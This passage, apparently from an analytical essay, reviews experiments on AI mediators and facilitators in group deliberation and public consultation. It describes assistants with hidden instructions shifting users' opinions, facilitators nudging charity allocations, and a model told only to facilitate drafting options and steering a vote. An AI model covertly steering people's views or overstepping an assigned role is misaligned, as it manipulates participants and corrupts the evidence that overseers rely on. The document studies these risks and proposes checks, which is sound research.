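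Participants' own opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. Average agreement rose by about eight points. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Majorities grew in 29–32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement and minorities grew in 20–26%, so overall, opinions moved towards the majority.

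In 75 other groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement didn't change. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that the experiment can't show whether participants reasoned their way to common ground or the AI just found a framing everyone could accept. The unmediated groups strengthen this objection, because agreement changed when people read a synthesis but not when they read the original opinions. A synthesis may be easier to absorb, or it may sound like something the group has already agreed on.

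This effect may not require an AI. In an exploratory analysis, views converged about as much in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's text. Either way, a drafter can change what people want, so their approval of the final text is weaker evidence of what they wanted at the start.

### The test for bias

DeepMind also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. In three weekly sessions, every group discussed the same nine questions. There was some evidence that the groups moved in the same direction on five of them. For example, support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the number of people in prison, from 39% to 51% for making it easier to claim asylum, and from 42% to 57% for encouraging national pride. Views on Brexit didn't change.

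Opinions in separate groups might shift in the same direction because each group discovers the same good argument, or because the same biased AI writes statements for all of them. To find out which, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues converted every text into a list of numbers and measured its position on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then calculated what share of a group's statements fell on the "agree" side of its median opinion. Groups that saw a larger share of these statements did not move significantly further towards agreeing (estimated effect 0.11, standard error 0.07). They conclude that bias in the model did not cause the shifts.

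The result is reassuring but far from conclusive. The margin of error includes both zero and an effect twice as large as the estimate. A text's position on the line had a correlation of 0.64 with its writer's own rating, so the measure misses a good deal and might not detect a slant in emphasis.

A more serious problem is that the test measures differences between groups. Every group in the assembly used the machine, so if it had the same slant in all of them, there would be little difference to find. The mixed results on asylum and national pride count against a simple left-wing slant, but they don't rule out separate slants on separate topics, which Tsirtsis and colleagues found when models edited people's posts.

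In their later paper on democratic deliberation, Tessler and colleagues report that people in the experiment almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. These self-reports would miss any pressure that participants didn't notice.

The test also used an old model. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations and found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. A 126-word group statement can hold much less information than a long private chat, so a talkative facilitator may have more opportunity to persuade people than a drafter does.

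### What a ban on judging would cost

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing parts of the machine to see how much each contributed. In a summary in the later paper, Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election, meaning the predicted rankings and the voting rule together, contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed highly, but they give no effect size.

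Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) found in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* that an earlier version of the system did better than models that were only prompted. It also did better than a retrained drafter without the ranking step, so judging improved performance even when the drafter had been trained for the task.

If the ablation is right, a ban on judging removes the machine's most useful part. But much of that benefit comes simply from having many drafts and keeping the best one, which people can also do. Suppose the drafts' appeal to the group follows a bell curve. The table shows how far the chosen draft exceeds the average one, in standard deviations:

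| Number of drafts | A perfect vote chooses | An AI chooses, with a 0.5 correlation between predicted and real appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 |

A real vote on four drafts (1.03) therefore does better than this AI choosing among 16 (0.88). To match the vote, the AI's predictions would need a correlation of about 0.58. The specially trained model in the DeliberationBank study reached 0.48 for individuals' ratings. Predictions for a whole group should be more accurate because some of the errors cancel out, so the Habermas Machine's judge may well reach 0.58. It would need about 0.8 to match a vote on eight drafts. Real votes aren't perfect either, since people skim and get tired.

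The main drawback of using real votes is the reading time. Sixteen drafts of 126 words come to about 2,000 words, which takes a little over eight minutes to read at a normal speed. Reading them both before and after the criticisms would more than double the length of a 15-minute round. A group of five would probably be better off with four drafts.

If each of 300 people rates four randomly chosen drafts out of 16, every draft gets about 75 readers, including seven or eight of the 30. Everyone then votes on the best four. Each person reads at most eight drafts, which takes about four minutes, and the organisers can see how each camp rated each draft. In a large process, human votes on a longer list could therefore replace most of what the simulated election does.

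A longer list of drafts helps only if they differ. Tessler and colleagues note that the Habermas Machine had no mechanism to make its drafts diverse beyond a check for exact duplicates. Voting on 16 drafts with the same slant is no better than voting on three, so people still need to be able to add their own drafts.

DeepMind's small judge predicted participants' rankings better than a much larger off-the-shelf model, mainly because the researchers had trained it on people's preferences for this task. A company that replaced it with its ordinary chatbot would probably get worse predictions. It would also increase the circularity, because an ordinary chatbot reflects far more of the developer's existing rules than a judge trained mostly to imitate participants' rankings.

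Neither kind of selection deals with people who misstate their views. The Habermas Machine treats everyone's opinions as sincere, but someone who wants a 5 could write as if she wanted a 2 to move the text closer to her view. The volunteers had little reason to try this because nothing depended on the result, but people who expect a developer to adopt the rule would have more.

When Bakker and colleagues secretly omitted some members' opinions from the material for a statement, those members were more likely to dissent from it. The organisers of a consultation could easily overlook this reaction. If a draft left out the 30 people in the minority and each of them rated it half a point lower, the average over all 300 would fall by only 0.05, so the organisers would have to look at the minority's ratings separately.

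### Consensus statements between rounds of talk

*Beyond Moderation*, a working paper on a Stanford experiment, describes Dynamic Deliberation, a procedure for an online platform. Participants discuss an issue, the AI writes consensus statements, and participants vote on them before the next round. The AI also proposes a focus for the next round, so that the group refines and extends the areas where agreement is emerging.

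The conversations became more nuanced, and participants preferred both the conversations and their outcomes. The effects were strongest for people whose initial views were the most extreme, so the procedure looks promising for groups with opposing views. The procedure also addresses part of the complaint about the Habermas Machine, because participants talk to each other and argue about the AI's text.

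The procedure gives the AI agenda power over both the statements that go to a vote and the next topic. Suppose the 300 partly agree that the chatbot should refuse when others could get hurt, and also that adults may take risks with their own health. If the AI proposes refining the first idea, they will spend the next round working out reasons to refuse, whereas if it proposes the second, they will work out reasons to answer. Either choice is defensible, and a later vote on the statements wouldn't correct for the AI's choice of topic.

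The experiment tested the statements and the suggested topics together, so either could have caused the improvement. If the topics caused most of it, a restricted mediator could keep much of the benefit by listing three possible topics and letting the group choose.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

The clearest evidence that a slanted model changes opinions comes from a study of individuals rather than groups. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help, and the rest used an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

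People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as the unassisted group to argue for the assistant's side in their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unassisted group. Attitudes shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, while the opinions expressed in the posts shifted by about 0.5.

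For a consultation, this means the written contributions shifted more than twice as far as the writers' opinions. Organisers who collected only the text would overestimate how much opinions had changed, and could not separate that change from the change in the text.

Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the task produced noticeably slanted posts. Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's opinion, and 30% of those who disagreed with it, noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced. The researchers deliberately made the assistant's slant strong to see what was possible, so an ordinary model would probably have a smaller effect. They also didn't measure attitudes before the task.

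Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues filled that gap in a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured it. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of people who wrote alone. Views also shifted among the assisted writers who accepted none of the suggestions, about 30% of the group.

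Another group saw the same AI arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect than the live suggestions. This suggests that reading a slanted draft would change people's minds less than writing their own contributions with a slanted assistant, at least over the short period the study covered.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured opinions weeks beforehand and used four other topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The opinions of participants who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its side, while those of people who wrote unaided did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither made a difference.

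Participants have a right to know that a model is involved, but knowing it may not protect them, so organisers may not be able to rely on honest labels. Williams-Ceci has raised the possibility that a warning next to each suggestion would work better, but these experiments didn't test that.

Half a point on a five-point scale is an eighth of its length, or about 1.2 points on the refusal scale. That is less than the shift of almost 3 points that a take-it-or-leave-it draft could achieve in the earlier example. But the strict form of the restriction would not prevent the smaller shift, because suggesting sentences for a person's own contribution counts as facilitation.

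### When a coin flip sets the AI's lean

A better way to measure steering is to assign the slant at random. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin did this with individual experts. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data, to analyse a dataset with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible answers. For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which answer the agent favoured, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

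On the four analytical decisions, the experts followed the agent's lean 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But its leans on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

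This last analysis was exploratory and used a small sample, but it suggests that keeping an AI out of the final decision achieves little if the AI has already guided the earlier steps. In a consultation, those steps could include deciding how many groups to report or which disagreement to discuss first. Each expert also worked alone with the agent, whereas among 300 people, someone on the losing side might well question a choice that a lone expert would accept.

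Asking people to explain their choices afterwards wouldn't reliably reveal the agent's influence. When the experts had to justify theirs, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

Repeated contact with a biased AI can also change how people judge things. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes a test in which people decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, saw a biased AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed their answers in about 33% of cases when the AI disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed. Their own judgments became more biased over the course of the test. Rating faces is very different from choosing values, but the result supports the worry that people's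 independent views will change while successive AI models learn from them.

None of these experiments randomly assigns a slant to a group's mediator, or compares AI and human drafters when real votes choose the text. A single trial could do both. People would write the drafts in some groups and an AI would write them in others. Some of the AI drafters would have hidden instructions to favour a stricter rule, and either a vote or a simulated election would select the winning draft.

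Such a trial need not be enormous. If group results vary with a standard deviation of 1 point on the refusal scale, about 63 groups per condition would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a half-point shift. DeepMind's comparison with human mediators used 75 groups. Detecting a shift of 0.2 points, the size of the single edit in the earlier example, would take nearly 400 groups per condition.

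## Experiments in which the AI only facilitates

An AI that neither drafts nor judges can still ask questions, prompt quiet people, summarize the discussion and help with wording. Researchers have tested such facilitators on several thousand people, with mixed results. In one experiment, groups with an AI facilitator found the right answer far more often. In another, facilitation changed how groups divided real money without bringing them significantly closer to agreement.

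### Facts that only one person knows

AI facilitation helped most in a task with a right answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose between fictional candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as teaching or funding, rated "average", "good" or "exceptional". The best candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings. All three members could see the same four attributes, and each could also see two that the others couldn't.

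Psychologists call this a hidden-profile task, because the best option becomes clear only when people share what they know. These are the numbers of exceptional ratings:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Visible only to member 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Visible only to member 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Visible only to member 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

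Before they talk, member 1 prefers A, member 2 prefers B and member 3 prefers C. Groups often fail at such tasks because they spend their time discussing facts that everyone already knows.

The facilitator was OpenAI's GPT-5. Whenever somebody posted a message, GPT-5 scored how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member or argue against an emerging favourite. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, it wrote a message of that kind. In some groups all three members saw the message, while in others each member had a private facilitator.

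Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) voted unanimously for A. With a shared facilitator, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), and the result was the same with private ones. People liked the shared facilitator better, and some who had a private one wished everybody could see the messages. Private facilitation would also be harder for outsiders to check, so organisers of a consultation have little reason to choose it for a group discussion.

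GPT-5 started the discussion with the names of the attributes but not the candidates' ratings, and it received a rating only when somebody typed it. The shared version was also told who held which attributes. If the facilitator had been given the ratings from the start, it could have hinted at the answer, and the experiment would then have measured how well people follow an AI. Because GPT-5 started without them, the information behind the better choices had to come from the members.

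Some of the gain may reflect greater agreement rather than greater accuracy. Only unanimous votes counted as correct, and members earned a bonus only if all three chose A. With either kind of facilitator, the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high as without one. In some groups, two members who already favoured A may simply have persuaded the third. The summaries also did part of the group's work by listing each candidate's exceptional ratings, since the correct choice was the candidate with the most.

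### When more facts don't change the decision

A similar facilitator had no such success in Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues' *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2026), an experiment in which 281 groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Some groups had no help, and some saw a single reminder to share what they knew. Others were facilitated by a human, who was an ordinary participant, or by OpenAI's older GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds. Neither facilitator had information about the cities.

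Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without help, a difference of 0.61 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of the groups without it. But 23% of the groups with GPT-4o chose the best city, compared with 31% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

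If each group had added up the good and bad points it mentioned, 63% of those with GPT-4o would have chosen the best city. However, each member's information had favoured the same wrong city, Myloria, and the groups seem to have kept giving Myloria extra weight. Across all the groups, one more point in Myloria's favour roughly halved the odds of choosing the best city over it. One more point for the best city raised those odds by only about half, when equal weight would have doubled them.

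Small samples probably don't explain the difference between the two experiments. The published figures for the city task allow for a gain from the AI of at most about 7 percentage points, far below the 24 points in the hiring task.

Several differences between the designs could explain it. The hiring groups began with three different favourites, so member 1 never faced two people united against her. They also knew the rule for finding the best candidate, whereas the city groups had to decide how much each fact should count. GPT-5, a newer model, chose when to post and challenged early agreement, while GPT-4o mostly posted on a schedule. Córdova and colleagues suggest that their task would have been harder if all members had leaned towards the same wrong candidate.

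The city task is probably the closer comparison for the 300 people deciding when a chatbot should refuse. They might all learn that two common medicines are dangerous together and still disagree about how much the danger should count against an adult's right to ask.

### Questions before the discussion

An AI can also help people prepare for a discussion without taking part in it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,173 Americans in groups of three. Each group discussed a real policy, such as letting police use live facial recognition in public. Beforehand, some people spent seven minutes with a chatbot that helped them reflect on their view, some wrote about the same questions alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

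The chatbot asked people what their view rested on, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how somebody who disagreed might argue. It was instructed not to praise or criticise anyone's position, and not to try to make anyone less extreme. It did a little more than ask questions, because it could raise an opposing consideration itself and it ended by summing up the person's view.

Li and colleagues measured the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which scores messages on qualities such as how well they justify a position and how they treat counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, which means that about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected alone. Reflecting alone produced no detectable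 improvement over the video and made people's positions slightly more extreme.

All of the benefit came from groups whose members disagreed at the start, which is encouraging for a process with two opposed camps. The scores may be biased, though, because Google's Gemma 4 both ran the chatbot and scored the discussions. People who had just talked to it may have picked up phrases that it rates highly. The researchers compared its scores with those of another Google model and with human judgments of 108 messages, which makes a serious error less likely.

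The chatbot also affected when people changed their minds. During preparation, 13.8% of those who used it switched between supporting, opposing and being neutral, compared with 7.4% of those who reflected alone and 6.4% of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, the average size of opinion changes was almost the same in all three conditions. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people.

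Equal amounts of change are weak evidence for this, because two groups can move equally far in opposite directions. The direction of change also did not differ between conditions, which is more reassuring. But with only 40 to 50 groups for each policy in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a small slant on a single policy.

The timing matters if organisers collect opinions before people meet. At these rates, about 41 of the 300 would switch sides during a chat with the AI, compared with 19 during an unrelated video. The lenient camp leads the strict camp by ten people, so the 22 extra switches could put the strict camp ahead if most went in its favour. Organisers can reduce this risk by recording everyone's view before the chatbot starts and holding the vote after the discussion.

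Other evidence shows more directly that questions can move opinions. *Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, reports two experiments with a total of 5,000 people. An AI prompted some participants to set out arguments for their position, while others received different help, such as grammar correction. The questions made people with extreme positions on gun regulation significantly more moderate. In the second experiment, which covered abortion, handguns and voter identification, people with extreme views also became more moderate and gave more to causes associated with the other party. Only part of the effect remained after a month.

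Participants felt as much in control with the questions as with the other kinds of help. But if 40 of the 300 wanted a 1 and 10 wanted a 9, moving each of them one point towards the middle would raise the average, even though the AI had treated everyone alike.

### Recaps and real money

The best evidence that a facilitator can steer a group comes from Parisi, Thain and colleagues' *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026). In two experiments, 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide a total of $7,200 among nine charities. Each group held three five-minute discussions, each about a different set of three charities. Before and after each discussion, every member privately divided the money. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence over the final donations.

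The larger experiment, with 675 people, compared two facilitators based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with no facilitator. One mainly summarised the discussion, while the other watched for problems, such as hasty agreement or a silent member, and responded mostly with questions. On a 100-point scale, agreement rose by an average of 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the questioner. The differences were not significant, and there was little room for improvement, since more than half of the unfacilitated discussions ended in perfect agreement.

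However, the Global Fund for Women's share of the money was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioner, and 3.8 points lower with the summariser, than in discussions without a facilitator. A proportionate shift of 5.5% on the refusal scale would be about half a point. Both facilitators were instructed to be neutral, and their instructions didn't mention any charity.

After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that recaps are the cause. When a facilitator repeats an unusual proposal, it becomes more prominent and may sound more legitimate. With the summariser, people sent about 14 messages per discussion and the AI sent about four. A proposal that somebody mentions once appears in one of those 18 messages, or in five if every recap repeats it.

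This can move the average only if the unusual proposals tend to pull it in the same direction, which is plausible here but untested. In one unfacilitated discussion, a participant called the women's charity "too vague" and wanted to split everything between the other two. If more people wanted to give the charity nothing than wanted to give it most of the money, repeating both kinds of proposal would still reduce its share.

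But recaps are probably not the whole explanation, because the questioner summarised less and was associated with the larger shift. Its questions could also contain recaps, though. In one discussion, it asked how the others felt about one member's idea of dividing the money equally "but prioritizing women and the forest". Gemini may also have had a view of the charities from its training data, since they are real organisations.

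The steering analysis was exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not designed the experiment to test it. They compared nine charities under two facilitators, so at the usual 5% threshold about one of the 18 comparisons would look significant by chance. The result for the women's charity was much stronger, with a p-value below 0.001. However, the responses of three people who have just agreed on a split are not independent, and a test that treated them as independent would overstate the certainty. The finding needs a planned replication before anyone relies on the figure of 5.5 points.

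The smaller experiment shows how easily a facilitator starts to do other tasks. Parisi and colleagues gave Gemini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini a short instruction to help the group explore its options and reach an exact split. The researchers called the AI's work facilitation, but in one transcript GPT-5 mini drafted the options itself. It opened by offering three splits before anyone had suggested a number, and one participant replied "option b". It later calculated averages of the group's proposals and asked people to accept them.

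In another discussion, one member wanted to split the money 50–50 between two animal charities and leave nothing for an orphans' charity, though she said she could change her mind. Another had first proposed 40–40–20. Gemini repeated both proposals and, once the second person said 50–50 would be fine too, put that split to the group. It asked whether anyone wanted to argue for the orphans, and nobody did. Less than three minutes after the discussion began, it announced a unanimous decision to give them nothing. Gemini chose when to stop looking for alternatives, though the group might well have made the same decision anyway.

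### Feeling included

Participants in the larger charity experiment preferred discussions with a facilitator, and many of those who did said the facilitator had included everyone. In their written explanations, 90 comments about the summariser and 106 about the questioner mentioned inclusion. Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion, because participation was no more equal with a facilitator. The variance in messages per person was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summariser and 2.14 with the questioner.

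The evidence for the illusion is weaker than the phrase suggests. After each round, participants rated how heard and understood they had felt on a five-point scale. The average was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either facilitator. People gave inclusion as a reason for liking the facilitator, but they didn't rate themselves as more included. They may have thought it had helped somebody else, or inclusion may just be a natural thing to praise in a facilitator.

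The AI summariser wrote an average of 186 words per discussion, more than the 128 words the three people wrote together. In the smaller experiment, Gemini and GPT-5 mini each wrote more than 500 words, about five times as much as the whole group. Claude Haiku wrote far less, and people liked it least. An organiser who chose a facilitator by satisfaction ratings might therefore get one that dominates the conversation.

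In the city experiment, GPT-4o got more people to contribute, but participants did not report a greater ability to contribute or to influence the decision. It addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. Some people found this useful, while one said it had "singled me out".

Groups of three may have little unequal participation to correct. In the hiring experiment too, the facilitator did not change how evenly people contributed. Prompting might make more difference in a group of ten, where two or three people could stay silent for an hour.

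Counting messages also doesn't fully measure inclusion. Suppose that two of the 30 people who want a conditional rule are in a room of ten. They can speak as often as everyone else and still have very little influence if the facilitator never returns to their suggestion. Organisers would learn more by checking how many proposals from each camp reached the final vote, and by asking each camp's members whether the group had understood their argument.

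### Common ground or a missing view

Recaps can cause another problem when most people in a group already agree. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of AI in discussions of Dutch climate policy. A "supportive" AI summarised the discussion, pointed out common ground and suggested compromises. A "deliberative" AI looked for a missing view and argued for it, using evidence from a prepared set of documents. It took such views from profiles the researchers had built from a survey of more than 12,000 people.

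With the supportive AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they had leaned at the start. With the deliberative AI, most groups became more moderate. Participants also said the deliberative AI helped them understand other opinions, while the supportive AI was better at finding common ground.

The experiment involved only 16 students, who tried both kinds of AI, so Xia and colleagues call the results descriptive rather than conclusive. A group that moves further in one direction isn't necessarily making a mistake, since it may have heard a good argument. But the comparison raises a question about what facilitation should include, because the deliberative AI reduced the pull of the majority by adding arguments. Researchers who study facilitation call this a content intervention, whereas managing turns or asking for contributions is a process intervention. GPT-5's devil's-advocate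 messages in the hiring experiment fall somewhere between the two.

A content intervention gives the AI more power to steer the discussion, because it decides which view is missing and how well to argue for it. It could argue well for a conditional rule and poorly for a rule of never refusing. A safer version for the 300 is for the software to show a room where everyone is lenient a statement that a strict participant in another room wrote in her own words. Someone still has to choose the statement, but organisers could let the strict camp pick it or draw one at random.

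### Help with wording since 2023

Help with wording looked almost harmless in an early experiment. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired people for online conversations about a divisive political topic. In some pairs, one person had an AI assistant that suggested other ways to phrase that person's messages, and could accept, change or ignore the suggestions. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Their positions on policy did not change.

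Later writers took this as evidence that such help does not sway opinions. *Toward building deliberative digital media* says that the method "has been shown to not bias or influence user opinions". It also raises the concern that showing people an AI's consensus statement might be "leading the witness".

Tsirtsis and colleagues found shifts in reworded messages, and Williams-Ceci found shifts in writers' own opinions. These findings don't support such a clear contrast, but they don't contradict the 2023 result either. A short conversation can leave two people's opinions unchanged even if the assistant has made several messages milder or firmer. The 2023 experiment measured positions on policy, whereas a consultation also uses the messages as evidence of what people want.

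Suppose a strict participant writes "anyone who wants this information is up to no good", and the AI suggests "I worry about how some people might use this". The new sentence is more polite and will probably get a better response, but it is also a weaker claim, so a model that sorts the 300 statements might put it with the conditional group. Organisers can avoid this by using the polite version in the conversation and keeping the original for the record.

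### From a right answer to a question of values

The facilitator in the hiring experiment also steered its groups, since it raised the share that agreed on A by 24 points. This was an improvement because A had the most exceptional ratings. When groups gave less to the Global Fund for Women, there was no way to tell whether the change was an improvement or a mistake. The same message, such as a question about an option the group has ignored, may correct a decision in one task and bias it in the other.

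Part of the benefit should still carry over, because disagreements about values often involve facts. One of the 300 may be a pharmacist who knows which combinations of medicines kill people, and another may know that instructions for picking locks are in any library. A facilitator that gets them to share what they know helps both camps. But the city experiment suggests that people may not give the new facts much weight. Even if they did, the facts would not settle how far a chatbot should protect adults from themselves.

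The reflective chatbot experiment is the best evidence of a benefit on contested questions, because it measured the quality of the discussion, which can be done without a right answer. Better arguments don't guarantee a better rule, but people on the losing side may find it easier to accept a rule if they have heard the reasons for it.

The experiments also differ in what the AI could know about the options:

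| Experiment | Options | Main benefit | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Córdova and colleagues | Fictional candidates | More correct unanimous votes | Towards the right answer |
| Alsobay and colleagues | Fictional cities | More facts shared, by more people | None detected |
| Li and colleagues | Real policies | Better discussions between people who disagreed | Earlier changes of mind, but no overall difference |
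| Parisi and colleagues | Real charities | People preferred it | Up to 5.5 points less for one charity |
| Xia and colleagues, supportive AI | Real policies | Better at finding common ground | Two of four groups moved further in their original direction |

With fictional candidates and cities, the researchers could keep the facilitator from knowing which option was better. The steering result comes from a task with real charities, where this was impossible. The five experiments differ in too many other ways to show that ignorance prevents steering. Researchers could test this fairly simply by repeating the charity task with letters in place of the charities' names in everything the facilitator reads. If the shift disappeared, the model's opinions of the charities would be a likely cause, but if it remained, the recaps would be a more likely one.

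An AI mediator is hardest to keep ignorant when the question concerns its own rules. The developer has already trained the model to refuse some requests and answer others, and instructions cannot undo that training. The strict form of the restriction stops the model from writing or choosing the rule but does not remove the leanings it acquired in training.

Organisers can still limit what data the facilitator receives. A count of messages is enough to show that three of ten people haven't spoken, so the facilitator doesn't need the text of the discussion for that. Ordinary software can keep the count, in which case the language model's leanings can't affect the task.

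### Which acts steer least

None of these experiments tested asking, prompting, recapping and rewording separately, so any ranking of how much each one steers people is partly guesswork. Prompting quiet people probably steers least. In the city experiment it helped bring out more facts, and the researchers detected no effect on the choice. A facilitator could still be biased in whom it prompts, but organisers can check this by counting the prompts for each camp. They can also set a fixed rule, such as inviting anyone who has been silent for ten minutes to speak.

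Asking questions is harder to judge. The safest method is to give everyone the same published questions, since the AI then has no choice to make. But when Li and colleagues tried something similar, by having people reflect alone on the chatbot's three questions, it did not measurably improve the discussion. The benefit seems to depend on a conversation in which the AI responds to each person, which also makes its influence difficult to check. Organisers who want the benefit could publish the chatbot's instructions and have people on each side read a sample of the conversations for leading questions.

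Recapping probably carries more risk, because the AI chooses which proposals to repeat and can make them sound like the group's position. A table showing each person's current proposal once would keep much of the benefit. It works well for numbers or fixed options but less well for arguments, which someone has to summarize. Participants could take turns summarizing, so that one model's bias doesn't affect all 30 rooms.

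Rewording seems the riskiest of the four in a consultation that relies on written contributions, because it changes the evidence before anyone else sees it. Correcting spelling and grammar is much safer than rewriting for tone or clarity. In *Beyond argumentation*, grammar correction moderated extreme positions on gun regulation less than the AI's questions did. Grammar correction is therefore a reasonable default for people who want help with their writing, as long as the organisers keep the original text.

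## How deployed processes divide the tasks

Organisers outside the laboratory have already had to decide which of these tasks to give to a model. Three of the five processes in the table dealt with rules for chatbots. The other two use AI on a much larger scale. They are the UK government's consultation tool, which deals with public policy, and Community Notes on the social network X, which deals with misleading posts.

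| Process | Who wrote the input | Who grouped it | Who drafted the text | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | The public, after 21 starter statements from researchers | Software, using votes | Researchers, by hand | The public's votes, up to a cut-off the researchers set |
| Consult (2025) | The public | A model, with themes that officials could edit | Officials | The government |
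| Collective dialogues (2023) | The public | Facilitators, by demographic group | GPT-4, then facilitators with advice from experts and the public | Facilitators picked the clauses, and the public voted on the whole |
| Community Notes (AI writers since 2025) | X users, by posting and by requesting notes | Software, which places raters by their past ratings | People and AI writers | Human ratings, after models had filtered many of the AI drafts |
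| OpenAI's collective alignment (2025) | The public, by ranking answers from a model | A model or a researcher | A model or a researcher | OpenAI staff |

### A constitution written by hand

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans what rules an AI chatbot should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 people proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted the voters into two groups, and the researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution. No AI mediator wrote or picked anything, so the process comes close to the strict form of the restriction, except that the researchers drafted the constitution instead of the participants.

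The organisers still had a lot of discretion. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. They wrote 21 starter statements, seven of them directly inspired by the constitution Anthropic already used. They also removed about three quarters of the public's statements as duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a constitution couldn't give the model that ability. This was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but an AI agent that can send email could report a crime. The organisers had therefore used a technical judgment to settle whether an AI should report crimes, which is a question about values.

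The researchers ranked the 275 statements by estimating what share of each group agreed with each one and multiplying the shares. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would score 0.72. They then took statements from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, because Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 and a similar length seemed safer for training. The cut-off was 0.723, so this example would just have missed it.

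Because the shares are multiplied, the score also depends on the number of groups. Suppose that 95% of the lenient camp, 95% of the strict camp and 30% of the 30 people with a conditional rule agree with a statement. If the software puts the 30 in the strict group, the statement scores 0.79 and passes. If it gives them their own group, the statement scores 0.27 and fails.

The researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote each one as an instruction for comparing two answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The new wording always favours the more respectful answer, even when a chatbot already satisfies the original. The researchers didn't specify which principle should take priority when two conflict, so training determined that. Huang and colleagues acknowledge these "researcher degrees of freedom". To limit them, two or three people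 worked independently at the main steps and settled their differences by consensus.

Researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, the public's and Anthropic's, which shared about half their concepts. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias than the other in all nine categories of a standard test and did as well in mathematics and language. This is good evidence that the text of a constitution affects a model. But only one team wrote a public constitution, so nobody knows how different a second team's version would have been.

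### Fifty thousand responses

A few people can read 275 statements, but not 50,000. The UK government's Consult tool is used to sort responses at that larger scale in three steps, according to the government's evaluation report. A model proposes a long list of themes for each question, officials add, edit or remove themes, and the model assigns every response to one or more of the resulting themes. DSIT's transparency record, *Consult*, states that the tool makes no policy decisions.

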